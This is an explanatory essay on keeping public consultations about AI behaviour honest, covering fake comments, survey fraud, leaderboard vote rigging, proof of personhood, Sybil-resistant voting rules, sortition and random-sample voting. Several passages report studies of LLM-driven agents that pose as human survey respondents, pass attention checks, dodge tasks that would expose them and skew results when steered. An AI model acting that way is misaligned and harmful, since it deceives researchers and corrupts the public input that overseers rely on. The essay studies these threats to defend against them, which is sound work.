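A verifiable count can't show who is behind the ballots. If one person controls 50 accounts, the proofs and receipts still work, but the result is wrong. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, which *SmartphoneDemocracy* (Jóźwik and Pouwelse, 2025) defines as one adversary creating many fake identities to gain disproportionate influence.

Governments limit this problem in elections by keeping a register of voters. Online consultations rarely have one, and a survey company's membership list records accounts, which may not each belong to a different real person. Four kinds of account can distort a result even if every response is counted correctly.

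| Who is behind the account | Is there a real person? | Only one account each? | Are the answers that person's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot, meaning a program that answers by itself | No | Not applicable | No |
| One person with many accounts | Yes | No | Yes, but repeated |
| A person who lets an AI answer | Yes | Yes | Partly or not at all |
| A person who rents out their identity | Yes | Yes | No |

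Votes from bots, duplicate accounts, people who hand their answers to an AI and people who rent out their identity all look the same when published, but the remedies differ. Checking that each account belongs to a different person would stop the bots and duplicate accounts, but not the other two.

### Fake comments sent to regulators

US agencies invite public comments before they change a rule, and almost anyone can send one. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. An investigation by the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million were fake, the Associated Press reported (Arbel, 2021).

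Fake comments came from both sides of the net neutrality dispute. The largest broadband companies secretly funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of them. According to Law & Crime, these comments used real people's names and personal details without their consent. The broadband companies had hired marketing firms to find supporters, but three of those firms submitted bogus comments instead. The three firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. A California college student who supported net neutrality apparently sent another 7.7 million comments under invented names, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

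Investigators needed the powers of a state prosecutor to establish this. According to *Fake Comments*, the report by the New York Office of the Attorney General, they obtained tens of thousands of internal emails, planning documents, invoices and bank records, along with hundreds of millions of data records. The report came out more than three years after the repeal. An AI company that suspects fraud in its survey cannot demand anyone's bank records. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier argued at the time that investigators had caught the fake comments because the comments were relatively crude, and that AI would soon write convincing ones in large numbers.

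A case in Southern California shows how hard it is to tell what happened without such an investigation. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees, though its agenda items usually attract fewer than six comments. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

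The agency's security staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders and asked whether the messages were theirs. Only five people replied, of whom two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the messages. Even if those five had been a random sample, the true share of unauthorised messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The AI's role is also unclear. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, and the consultant who ran the campaign said it had made it easy for them to speak up. If so, many senders may have been real opponents of the fees who let software write their letters. The agency could not tell from the emails whether this was the case or whether someone had used people's names without asking.

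The emails may not have decided the vote. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it, but nearly 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

Similar accusations have followed elsewhere. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that officials in North Carolina had found constituents who denied sending messages about gas projects. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) described seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in several parts of the country. In the San Francisco Bay Area, opponents accused a group of using AI, and the group claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters. Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) reported that the oil company had given the group $150,000.

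### AI respondents in online surveys

Both Anthropic and OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people rather than opening an inbox to everyone. A paid survey panel is harder to enter than an open inbox, but it may still let in fake participants. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that takes online surveys by itself. It sends each question to an AI model, in this case OpenAI's o4-mini, with a prompt of about 500 words that tells the model to answer as an invented person of a given age, income, education and political party. The program keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them, and it types with pauses and spelling mistakes.

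Westwood tested the program 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, which are questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some researchers also try to expose AIs with tasks that are easy for an AI and hard for most people, such as writing code in FORTRAN. The program declined 97.7% of these tasks and so avoided exposing itself.

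It could also push a survey in a chosen direction. When asked to name America's main military rival, the program answered China 86.3% of the time. That fell to 11.7% after Westwood added one sentence telling it never to be negative about China. Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 participants, and calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents, depending on the poll, could have changed which candidate was ahead. These numbers are small partly because the race was close, but the public is also often closely divided on the questions that matter most in a model specification.

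False participants could have even more influence in a process like Collective Constitutional AI, where the average person voted on about 38 of the 275 statements. Fifty accounts that voted on every statement would have been 5% of the participants but cast about a quarter of the votes.

Survey companies replied that Westwood had shown only part of what an attacker would need. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that completing a survey is much easier than joining a managed panel and staying on it, because the company tracks each member's devices, history and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans,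 Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a co-founder of Prolific's competitor CloudResearch, compared completing a survey to taking money from a piggy bank, and getting onto a panel and staying there to taking it from a bank vault. Westwood had already acknowledged that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for the survey, and that polls that recruit people at random by telephone or postal address are probably immune.

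Two later studies tried to measure how many AI respondents are now on the panels. Prolific paid for one of them and built the detector it used. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that the detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned bots. However, the researchers had recruited only people with high approval ratings, and Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the detector.

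In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests into one survey instead of relying on a survey company's detector. They first gave the survey to 211 people in person to find out how often humans fail the tests. They kept the five tests that humans almost always passed and ordinary AI agents often failed. The most effective one flagged answers typed too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Another asked for an unlikely answer in transparent text, which only a program would read.

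| Where the respondents came from | Number of people or accounts | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

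The samples are small, and Prolific's rate does not differ significantly from the in-person rate. Some of the failures were probably people who pasted in text, not AI agents. Still, the figures show that the failure rate depends heavily on the recruitment company. The tests did not include PureSpectrum, which recruited participants for Collective Constitutional AI in 2023.

The suspected AI responses also changed the survey's findings. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to fill in online surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The Mechanical Turk sample looked far more tolerant of the practice than the people interviewed in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspect responses.

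Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could beat the tests. The tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen the survey. One designer, who knew all the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that they never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. The researchers conclude that nobody could make money this way. That should deter people who want the fee, but it is much less likely to deter a company or government that wants to change what an AI model says. Fifty completed surveys would cost it about $310, plus whatever it paid for the accounts.

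This result also creates a problem for public auditability, which requires that outsiders have the data, code and records they need to repeat and check a process. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests so that attackers cannot prepare for them. But if an organiser keeps its tests secret, nobody outside can check why it removed participants. Publishing the tests after the survey would let outsiders review the exclusions, but it would also help anyone who wanted to attack the next survey.

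### Borrowed answers and bought accounts

Many real participants already use AI for part of the work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have had harmless reasons, but many of the answers seemed to come from an AI, and one contained the phrase "I don’t experience confusion in the same way humans do". In another study the paper cites, up to 24% of participants used AI for a task after the researchers had asked them not to.

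Rilla and colleagues describe a continuum of chatbot use from a little help to complete delegation, with no clear cut-off. At one end, a person asks a chatbot to translate an opinion they already hold, and at the other, they paste in the question and submit the chatbot's answer, perhaps without reading it. Someone in between might start with a vague view and adopt the chatbot's better-worded one. AI-written answers vary less than human ones and lean towards the norms of rich Western countries, so they make a group look more united than it is.

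Chatbot-written answers matter more for a model specification than for most surveys. If chatbots had written many of the explanations that OpenAI collected, the company would have been partly consulting its own or its competitors' models about how models should behave. Participants are less likely to use a chatbot when voting on short statements, because clicking "agree" is easier than asking one.

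Other accounts belong to real people who misrepresent who they are. Litman and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data, which many researchers had taken for bots. They showed the account holders pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is called a brinjal in India. The respondents gave the Indian name 96% of the time. The researchers then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found people, often with little English, who answered surveys for a living. They also found Facebook posts by people buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts. Litman's company sells protection against such fraud, but the video interviews are strong evidence that these respondents were human.

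The trade in accounts weakens the defence that Rothschild and colleagues describe, because people may easily buy an account with a long, normal history that would be hard to build themselves. This harms a public input process more than a few careless answers would, because an organiser that believes it has consulted Americans may have consulted people elsewhere who chose "United States" from a menu to qualify for the fee.

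An organiser that shares a survey openly has even less protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian survey on foot care that was promoted through professional and social networks. The researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week, an apparently crude attack raised the total to 2,334 and buried the genuine answers. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the new responses.

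### An open vote on AI models

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to start in 2023, is the best-studied open vote on AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The votes do not set any model's values, but developers have a reason to want a high ranking because they advertise it.

The site gives each model a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the chance that A wins is

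1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, but one with a five-point lead should win only 50.7% of the time. The top models are often this close, so a small number of votes can change their order.

People can vote for a favourite model on Chatbot Arena even though the site hides the models' names. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues identified which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In their offline simulation of the site, roughly 1,000 dishonest votes were enough to move a model up or down the ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Rui Min and colleagues needed only hundreds of new votes, on top of about 1.7 million real ones, to raise a model's ranking. Their method was more efficient because scores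 are relative, so an attacker can lower a competitor's score by voting between two other models instead of waiting for the favoured model to appear.

Neither team attacked the live site, and both assumed in their figures that its defences would not stop the votes. Chatbot Arena already limited how fast people could vote, blocked some automated traffic and looked for suspicious users. After working with Huang's team, its developers began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a Google service that tries to distinguish people from programs. These measures make an attack more expensive, but a login also makes the site less open, and that openness attracted many of its voters. When Zhang and colleagues added reCAPTCHA to four other checks, it caught few or no extra respondents on most panels.

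Removing votes can change a result as much as adding them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Jenny Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting two carefully chosen votes out of about 57,000 changed which model ranked first. Organisers have to delete votes they believe are fake, so in a close contest their judgement about a few suspicious accounts can decide the outcome.

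### Ways to prove that a participant is a person

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to one real person who holds no other account. In their talk *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood*, Merino and Ford (2025) compared four ways of providing it: official documents, biometrics, people vouching for one another, and showing up in person. They dismissed vouching as unusable in practice and ineffective against Sybil attacks, because false accounts can vouch for each other.

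Checking official documents is the most familiar way to verify participants. Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked". Merino and Ford object that identity checks invade privacy and that documents are not hard to fake or buy. Document checks also exclude people without documents. If a survey asks how a chatbot should discuss politics or religion, having to give an AI company a passport could deter the people who have most reason to be careful.

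Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues at OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and elsewhere, sets two requirements for such credentials. An issuer, such as a government, must give each person at most one. People must also be able to use it without revealing who they are, and neither the issuer nor the websites that accept it should be able to link one person's activity across sites, even if they share their records.

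A common way to meet both requirements is to store a secret number s in the credential. When the holder joins a vote called e, their device calculates a tag

T = h(s, e),

where h is a hash function that nobody can reverse. The device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that s belongs to a valid credential. If the same person tries to vote twice, the tag is the same both times and the system rejects the second ballot. In a different vote, e changes and so does the tag, so nobody can link the two.

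Jóźwik and Pouwelse use this kind of tag in a voting system based on the European Union's digital identity wallet, which lets people prove single facts about themselves, such as their citizenship, from a phone. Their design still needs a trusted body to check each wallet and issue the right to vote, which they describe as a temporary compromise. If an AI company filled that role, it could issue voting rights to people who do not exist, and their tags would all look valid. A European wallet would also cover only some participants in an international survey like OpenAI's.

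World ID, formerly part of Worldcoin, checks people's irises instead of their identity documents. A device photographs a person's irises, turns the pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already registered. This works in any country and for people without papers. Its drawbacks, according to Merino and Ford, include huge privacy problems and two kinds of error: refusing new people and accepting duplicates. Wrongful refusals become more common as membership grows, because each newcomer's code must differ from every member's. If the chance of a false match were one in a billion for each comparison, the system would wrongly refuse about 1% of newcomers once ten million people had joined.

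Spain's regulator ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting iris data in 2024, and Brazil's banned it in 2025 from paying people for scans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind World ID. If OpenAI used World ID to decide who could take part in a consultation, Altman would have an interest in both the company screening participants and the company running the consultation.

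Merino and Ford prefer in-person meetings. In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", which rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Everyone who wants a credential enters a hall by a set time, the doors close, and each person receives one token on the way out. Many towns could hold these events at the same time so that nobody could attend two. The method needs no documents or body scans, and it could include a private booth for issuing the fake credentials that protect voters from coercion. Encointer, a project in Zurich, runs regular gatherings on a similar principle. But people who are ill, care for children or live far from a meeting would struggle to attend, and few people would travel to one for a single survey about chatbots.

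### Idena and the people paid to hold accounts

Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, tried to check that each account belonged to a different person without requiring members to meet in person. All members logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve several puzzles. In each puzzle, they chose the order of pictures that made a sensible story. Nobody could solve two sets at once, and the puzzles were hard for programs of the time. Members who passed received an account with a vote and regular payments in Idena's currency.

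Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman studied the network from 2019 to 2022 in *Compressed to 0* (2024). According to Merino and Ford's summary, the puzzles seemed to keep automated accounts out, but groups that paid real people to solve them came to dominate the network. The groups' operators kept control of the accounts and benefited from scale and from knowing more than the people they paid. AI models have since improved so much that the puzzles would probably no longer keep automated accounts out.

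Every rented account in Idena passed the test legitimately, because a different person had solved the puzzles for each one. The accounts would also have passed better puzzles, passport checks or iris scans. Proof of personhood shows that a person exists and has only one account, but not that the opinions sent from it are their own. Prolific's identity checks have the same limit, and the 45% that Rilla and colleagues reported came from people who had passed those checks.

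Paying participants makes the problem of fake, duplicate and rented participants worse. Idena attracted people who wanted the income and did not care about the vote, and paid surveys attract some people like that too. Choosing participants by lottery offers some protection, because someone who rents identities in advance cannot be sure that any of them will be selected.

### Voting rules that tolerate false votes

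Since no check removes every false participant, some researchers have looked for voting rules that still give acceptable results when a known share of the votes is false. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) require such a rule to be both safe and live. A rule is safe if false voters cannot force through a change that most honest voters do not want. It is live if honest voters can make a change when they all agree, even if every false voter opposes it.

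Their rule adds imaginary votes for the status quo. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposal and 200 of them are false. The organiser adds 200 votes against, so the proposal needs more than 600 of the 1,200 votes to pass. If all 200 false voters support it, it still needs the votes of more than 400 of the 800 honest voters, a majority, because the imaginary votes cancel out the false ones. But if the false voters oppose it, more than 600 of the 800 honest voters must support it, over three quarters.

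| Share of votes that are false | Share of all real and false votes needed to pass | Share of honest voters needed if every false voter is against |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 52.5% | Over 55% |
| 10% | Over 55% | Over 61% |
| 20% | Over 60% | Over 75% |
| 30% | Over 65% | Over 93% |
| One third | Over 66.7% | Impossible |

Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can do better, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 of 300 votes are false, and the result is 200 for and 100 against. The honest voters may all have been in favour and the false voters all against, so the change should pass. Or the false voters may all have been in favour and the honest voters split 100 to 100, so it should fail. Any rule must give the same outcome in both cases because the counts are identical. If the failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk accurately measured the share of false voters there,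 that share would exceed the limit.

Honest people who do not vote make matters worse. Let σ be the share of false voters in the whole group and μ the share of honest people who stay away. If the absent people might all hold the opposite view, a rule can be safe and live only if

3σ + 2μ < 1.

If the honest people who vote are a random selection, the condition is 3σ + μ < 1, meaning that fewer than a third of the votes cast are false. In Collective Constitutional AI, the average participant voted on only about one statement in seven, which breaks the stricter condition even with no false voters. The looser condition could hold, because the software largely chose which statements each person saw. With about 140 honest votes on each statement, it would then hold if there were fewer than 70 false ones.

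Unlike proof of personhood, this defence works equally well against bots, duplicate accounts and rented identities, because the mathematics does not depend on why a vote is false. However, the organiser has to estimate how many votes are false, and the defence biases the outcome towards the status quo.

In *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) defend giving the status quo a special place. They argue that people offered a list of changes should always be able to reject them all, since otherwise whoever writes the list has already decided that something must change. They say a group voting on its first constitution should be able to choose to have none.

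In a vote on a model specification, the status quo would usually be the company's existing text. A higher estimate of the share of false votes makes that text harder to change, and the company would normally produce the estimate. For example, a proposal that 58% of participants support passes if the company assumes that 10% of the votes are false but fails if it assumes 20%.

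## Random selection and how to prove it was random

An attacker who wants 50 votes in an open consultation can create 50 accounts. This does not work under sortition, where participants are chosen by lottery, usually with quotas so that they resemble the population. Only invited people can take part, and the attacker can't know in advance who they will be. To control about 5% of a panel drawn purely at random, a briber would have to make deals with about 5% of the population before the draw, and almost none of those people would be chosen.

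This protection is weaker when few people accept. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2% to 5%. Suppose 3% of ordinary people accept an invitation but everyone the briber has paid does. The briber then needs to pay only 0.15% of the population for bribed people to make up about 5% of the volunteers. In the United States that would still be around 400,000 people.

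A lottery can be manipulated in other ways. Volunteers can lie about themselves to improve their chances. Once the members of an assembly are known, anyone can lobby, pay or threaten them. An organiser who draws the names in private can redraw until they like the result.

### Inviting thousands and choosing a few

Most organisers recruit in two stages. They invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. A computer then draws the panel from the pool. Citizens' assemblies are panels of this kind that discuss a public question and make recommendations. According to Flanigan and colleagues, more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries run them. Two assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

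If everyone accepted an invitation to serve, each person's chance of selection could be k/n, where k is the size of the panel and n the size of the population. In practice some groups, such as college graduates, accept more often than others, so organisers set quotas, which make the panel more representative but people's chances of selection less equal. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

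Suppose ten people volunteer for a panel of four, and eight of them are graduates. Half the population are graduates, so the quota requires two graduates and two non-graduates. Both non-graduates are certain to get a place, while each graduate has a one in four chance. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if one graduate claims not to have a degree.

| | Everyone is honest | One graduate lies |
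|---|---|---|
| Chance for each real non-graduate | 100% | 67% |
| Chance for each honest graduate | 25% | 29% |
| Chance for the graduate who lies | – | 67% |
| Average number of real non-graduates on the panel | 2 | 1.3 |

The fair way to select a panel is obvious when there is only one quota. Real assemblies set quotas on four to eight characteristics at once, which makes it hard even to find a panel that meets them all. Older programs added people one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a panel, but they did not control each person's chance of being on it.

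Flanigan and colleagues developed Leximin, an algorithm that controls these chances directly. It makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas, calculates the fairest probabilities for choosing among them, and adds another panel whenever that would make the chances fairer. When no other panel would help, it draws one from the collection at random using those probabilities.

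They compared Leximin with an older algorithm on data from ten real assemblies. One assembly chose 110 people from 1,727 volunteers, so with equal chances each volunteer would have had a 6.4% chance of selection. The older algorithm gave some volunteers a chance of 0.03% or less, while Leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%. The volunteers with very low chances under the older algorithm had many characteristics that were common in the pool. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used Leximin for more than 40 panels by June 2021. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) reports that the German citizens' assembly on nutrition also used an algorithm from this research.

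No algorithm can correct for a characteristic that the organiser leaves out of the quotas. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) argues that organisers should therefore find out which characteristics people care about. In its surveys, 1,727 people in the UK chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. The profiles included the usual details, such as age and region, along with party affiliation, concern about climate change, or both. An AI company would similarly have to choose whether to balance a panel by politics or by attitude to AI. If it left out attitude to AI, it could end up with a panel of AI enthusiasts.

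### What a volunteer gains by lying

Organisers can check a person's age and address against documents, but education is harder to check and opinions are harder still. In the example, the graduate who lied raised their chance of selection from 25% to 67% and took a place meant for someone else. Flanigan, Liang, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, studied three possible effects of lying: raising the liar's own chance, lowering another person's, and winning more seats for the liar's group. They found that Leximin is highly vulnerable to manipulation.

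De Azevedo and Gölz note in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) that, in the worst case, a lie can raise a volunteer's chance of selection under Leximin from almost zero to near certainty. The same is true of Nash, a method that maximises the product of everyone's chances. Both methods protect people with low chances but put no firm limit on high ones. Someone who claims a rare combination of characteristics that the quotas require may therefore be almost sure of a place.

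Keeping the highest chance of selection as low as possible limits what anyone can gain by lying, but it can leave some honest volunteers with almost no chance. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) proposes a compromise called Goldilocks, which penalises both chances that are too high and chances that are too low. On most of the real pools tested, it came close to the best possible result for both the highest and the lowest chance.

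De Azevedo and Gölz suggest making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. In the example, there are 28 ways to choose two of the eight graduates and only one way to choose both non-graduates, so there are 28 such panels and each would have a one in 28 chance of being selected. On data from real assemblies, this method did well at including people with different combinations of characteristics and at meeting quotas that nobody had set. They have put one of their algorithms on a website for people who run assemblies.

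These methods reduce the reward for lying, but none of them can detect whether a volunteer has lied. The reward also depends on knowing which characteristics are scarce in the pool, so an organiser who publishes the pool's composition while people can still apply makes lying easier.

### An organiser who keeps drawing

Suppose the public is evenly divided on whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion, and an organiser wants at least 25 supporters on a panel of 40. A single fair draw produces that many about 8% of the time. If the organiser draws 20 panels in private and announces the one it likes best, it has about an 80% chance of getting at least 25 supporters. The organiser would need to know or guess the volunteers' views, but application forms often ask about them. The chosen panel would meet every quota and would not look suspicious.

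One way to prove that a selection was random is to hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisation of by for* turn Leximin's probabilities into a simple lottery. They prepared a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, with the more probable panels appearing more than once. Lottery machines then drew three digits in front of the participants. Each volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels they were on, so someone on 47 of them could tell they had a 4.7% chance of being selected. Volunteers could also look up other people's chances, so they could easily have spotted a favoured volunteer placed on every panel.

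Rounding the probabilities to fit 1,000 panels changes them slightly. In Michigan this hardly reduced fairness, and *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) proves general limits on how much rounding can reduce it.

The Michigan lottery made the last step visible, but people still had to trust the earlier ones. An organiser could invite its friends instead of a random sample, or enter people in the pool who had never received an invitation. It could also prepare several lists of 1,000 panels and bring only its favourite to the lottery. Preventing this requires handling the original invitations as carefully as the final draw.

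### Randomness that nobody controls

Lottery machines are convincing to people in the room, but an online process needs a draw that anyone can check later. The organiser first publishes the list of people, the exact rule for choosing among them, and the source of random numbers it will use, along with a future time when it will read them. Anyone can then apply the rule to those numbers and see who was selected. If the list contains private information, the organiser can publish it in a sealed form, such as an encrypted file that can decrypt to only one list, and reveal it later.

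The organiser must fix both the list and the source of the random numbers before it sees the numbers. Otherwise it could arrange the list to suit the numbers, or try several sources and report the one it prefers. It must also commit to a single draw, or it could announce a technical problem and start again whenever the result was inconvenient.

In *Random-Sample Voting*, the cryptographer David Chaum (2022) prefers to take the random numbers for selection from a blockchain at a fixed time, and mentions share prices and city temperatures as other possible sources. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes new random numbers every minute. The beacon is convenient, but its users have to trust NIST not to choose the numbers or reveal them early.

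### How random-sample voting works

In Chaum's random-sample voting, people chosen in a public random draw receive ballots by post and vote online on a yes-or-no question. Outsiders can check both the draw and the count.

Each ballot form has a serial number, and three other numbers determine who receives it. The organiser picks two of these in secret and publishes them in encrypted form. The third comes from a public source afterwards. The sum of the three is a position on the list of eligible voters. If the list has 10,000 names, the secret numbers are 0 and 5,555, and the public number is 2,222, the form goes to person 7,777. If the public number were 6,000 instead, the sum would be 11,555, so the count would continue from the top of the list to person 1,555.

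The organiser cannot choose who receives the form, because it fixed its own numbers before the public number existed. Outsiders do not know the organiser's numbers, so they cannot work out who will receive the form. Splitting the organiser's part into two numbers lets auditors check one of them later without learning who received the form.

The form contains two ballots, each with its own codes for yes and no. The voter picks either ballot and enters the code for their choice on a website, which posts the code but not its meaning. They keep the other ballot, and after voting closes the organiser reveals what its codes meant, so the voter can check whether the printer swapped them. If one ballot on a form has swapped codes, there is an even chance that the voter will use the correct ballot and keep the misprinted one as evidence. To change 20 votes this way, an organiser would have to misprint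 about 40 forms, and about 20 voters would hold proof. If 5% of voters check, there is a 64% chance that at least one of those 20 will notice.

For the count, the organiser publishes 250 encrypted copies of a table that links codes, votes and voters, each with its rows in a different order. After the vote, a second public draw sorts the copies into five batches of 50, and the organiser opens different columns in each batch. Two batches let people check the codes, two show the result, and one shows who should have received a form. No single copy reveals enough to connect a person to a vote. To falsify the result, the organiser would have to guess which copies the draw would assign to the count and falsify only those. Helios used the same principle to check a shuffle against 80 extra shuffles.

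Once voting is over, the names of everyone who should have received a form become public, so auditors can ask them whether it arrived. In a more private version, randomly chosen verifiers each learn the name of one voter. The names stay secret until voting ends so that a coercer does not know whom to threaten during the vote, but Chaum acknowledges that someone who watched the envelopes being printed or posted could learn them early. Even if the draw is random, an organiser could add invented people to the list of voters and give votes to any who are drawn.

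A random sample doesn't need to be large. If the public is evenly divided, the chance that at least 576 of 1,000 randomly chosen voters say yes is less than one in a million, almost regardless of the population's size. This calculation assumes that the people who vote are a random selection, which stops being true if most of the people drawn ignore the letter inviting them to vote.

### Decoy ballots

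Random-sample voting needs a defence against vote buying because people vote at home, where a buyer can see their codes. Any eligible voter can therefore ask for a decoy ballot, which looks genuine but does not count. The organiser separately sends the person proof that it is a decoy, which they can keep to themselves. Buyers cannot tell decoys from real ballots, and people with decoys are glad to sell them.

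Parkes, Tylkin and Xia, in *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots*, modelled a buyer who has a limited budget and wants the answer to be yes. Buying a ballot from someone who would have voted yes anyway is a waste, so the buyer looks for people who are likely to vote no. Let θ be the chance that a person of a certain type would vote yes. If people of that type hold r real ballots and d decoys, the chance that a ballot bought from one of them is both real and a likely no is

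(1 − θ) × r ÷ (r + d).

With θ = 0.2 and ten real ballots, eight out of ten purchases would change a no to a yes. If the same group also holds ten decoys, only four out of ten would.

The decoys therefore have to go to the people a buyer would target. In simulations, Parkes and colleagues reduced the buyer's chance of changing the outcome to less than 1% with a number of decoys proportional to the number of ballots the buyer could afford. Giving decoys to a random selection of the people who ask for them worked almost as well as the best possible distribution. Distributing them evenly across the population didn't help, because the buyer still had as much reason to target people likely to vote no, and every decoy replaced a real ballot.

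The model assumes that the buyer offers everyone the same price. *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2017) drops that assumption and finds that if voters belong to separate groups, such as districts, a buyer who offers several prices can get people with decoys to sell cheaply and still buy real ballots in some groups. The buyer then wastes little money on decoys. Both results come from models with rational voters, so they do not show how real people would respond to an offer.

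### A proof and a trial

Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2018) designed Alethea, a voting protocol for samples so small that a few altered votes could change the outcome. They describe it as the first random-sample voting protocol that is both end-to-end verifiable and receipt-free. They model the voter and the voter's computer as separate parties, so they can state which of the two must be trustworthy for each guarantee.

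Basin and colleagues had to define some properties that ordinary elections do not need, including that the sample is random and that the people in it remain anonymous. They also analysed the probability that manipulated votes would go undetected. They used software to check most of the properties and proved the rest by hand. The software used a symbolic model, which assumes that encryption cannot be broken and considers only the messages sent. A proof of this kind can rule out flaws in the design, but the program later written from it can still fail, as happened with the French system in 2022.

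Chaum's system has had several public trials. The best documented took place at the World Forum for Democracy in Strasbourg in November 2017, where the roughly 2,000 attendees could vote on five of the forum's conclusions, including whether governments should make citizens' assemblies a permanent part of decision-making. The Random-Sample-Voting Project, which ran the trial, followed the sequence a public draw requires by publishing the rules and having them timestamped on the Bitcoin blockchain before it began collecting random numbers from the NIST beacon.

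Staff handed ballots to people as they arrived for the morning sessions, rather than to people chosen by the draw, and gave them stickers so that nobody would take a second ballot. The draw used a list of 10,000 numbered entries that did not correspond to real people. The trial therefore tested the software and the ballots but not whether outsiders could verify that a sample of voters was random.

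People cast 117 of the 834 real ballots that staff distributed, a turnout of 14%. The whole stack of decoys went missing during the event, and three decoys turned up among the votes. Chaum's website says that the technology, including decoy ballots, was used in a binding election at the Council of Europe. That is true, but it is little evidence that decoys deter anyone. The draw also produced 72 duplicate ballots, although the project had chosen a list of 10,000 to avoid them. The list was too short, since chance alone would have produced about 13 duplicates for each of the five questions, or about 65 in total.

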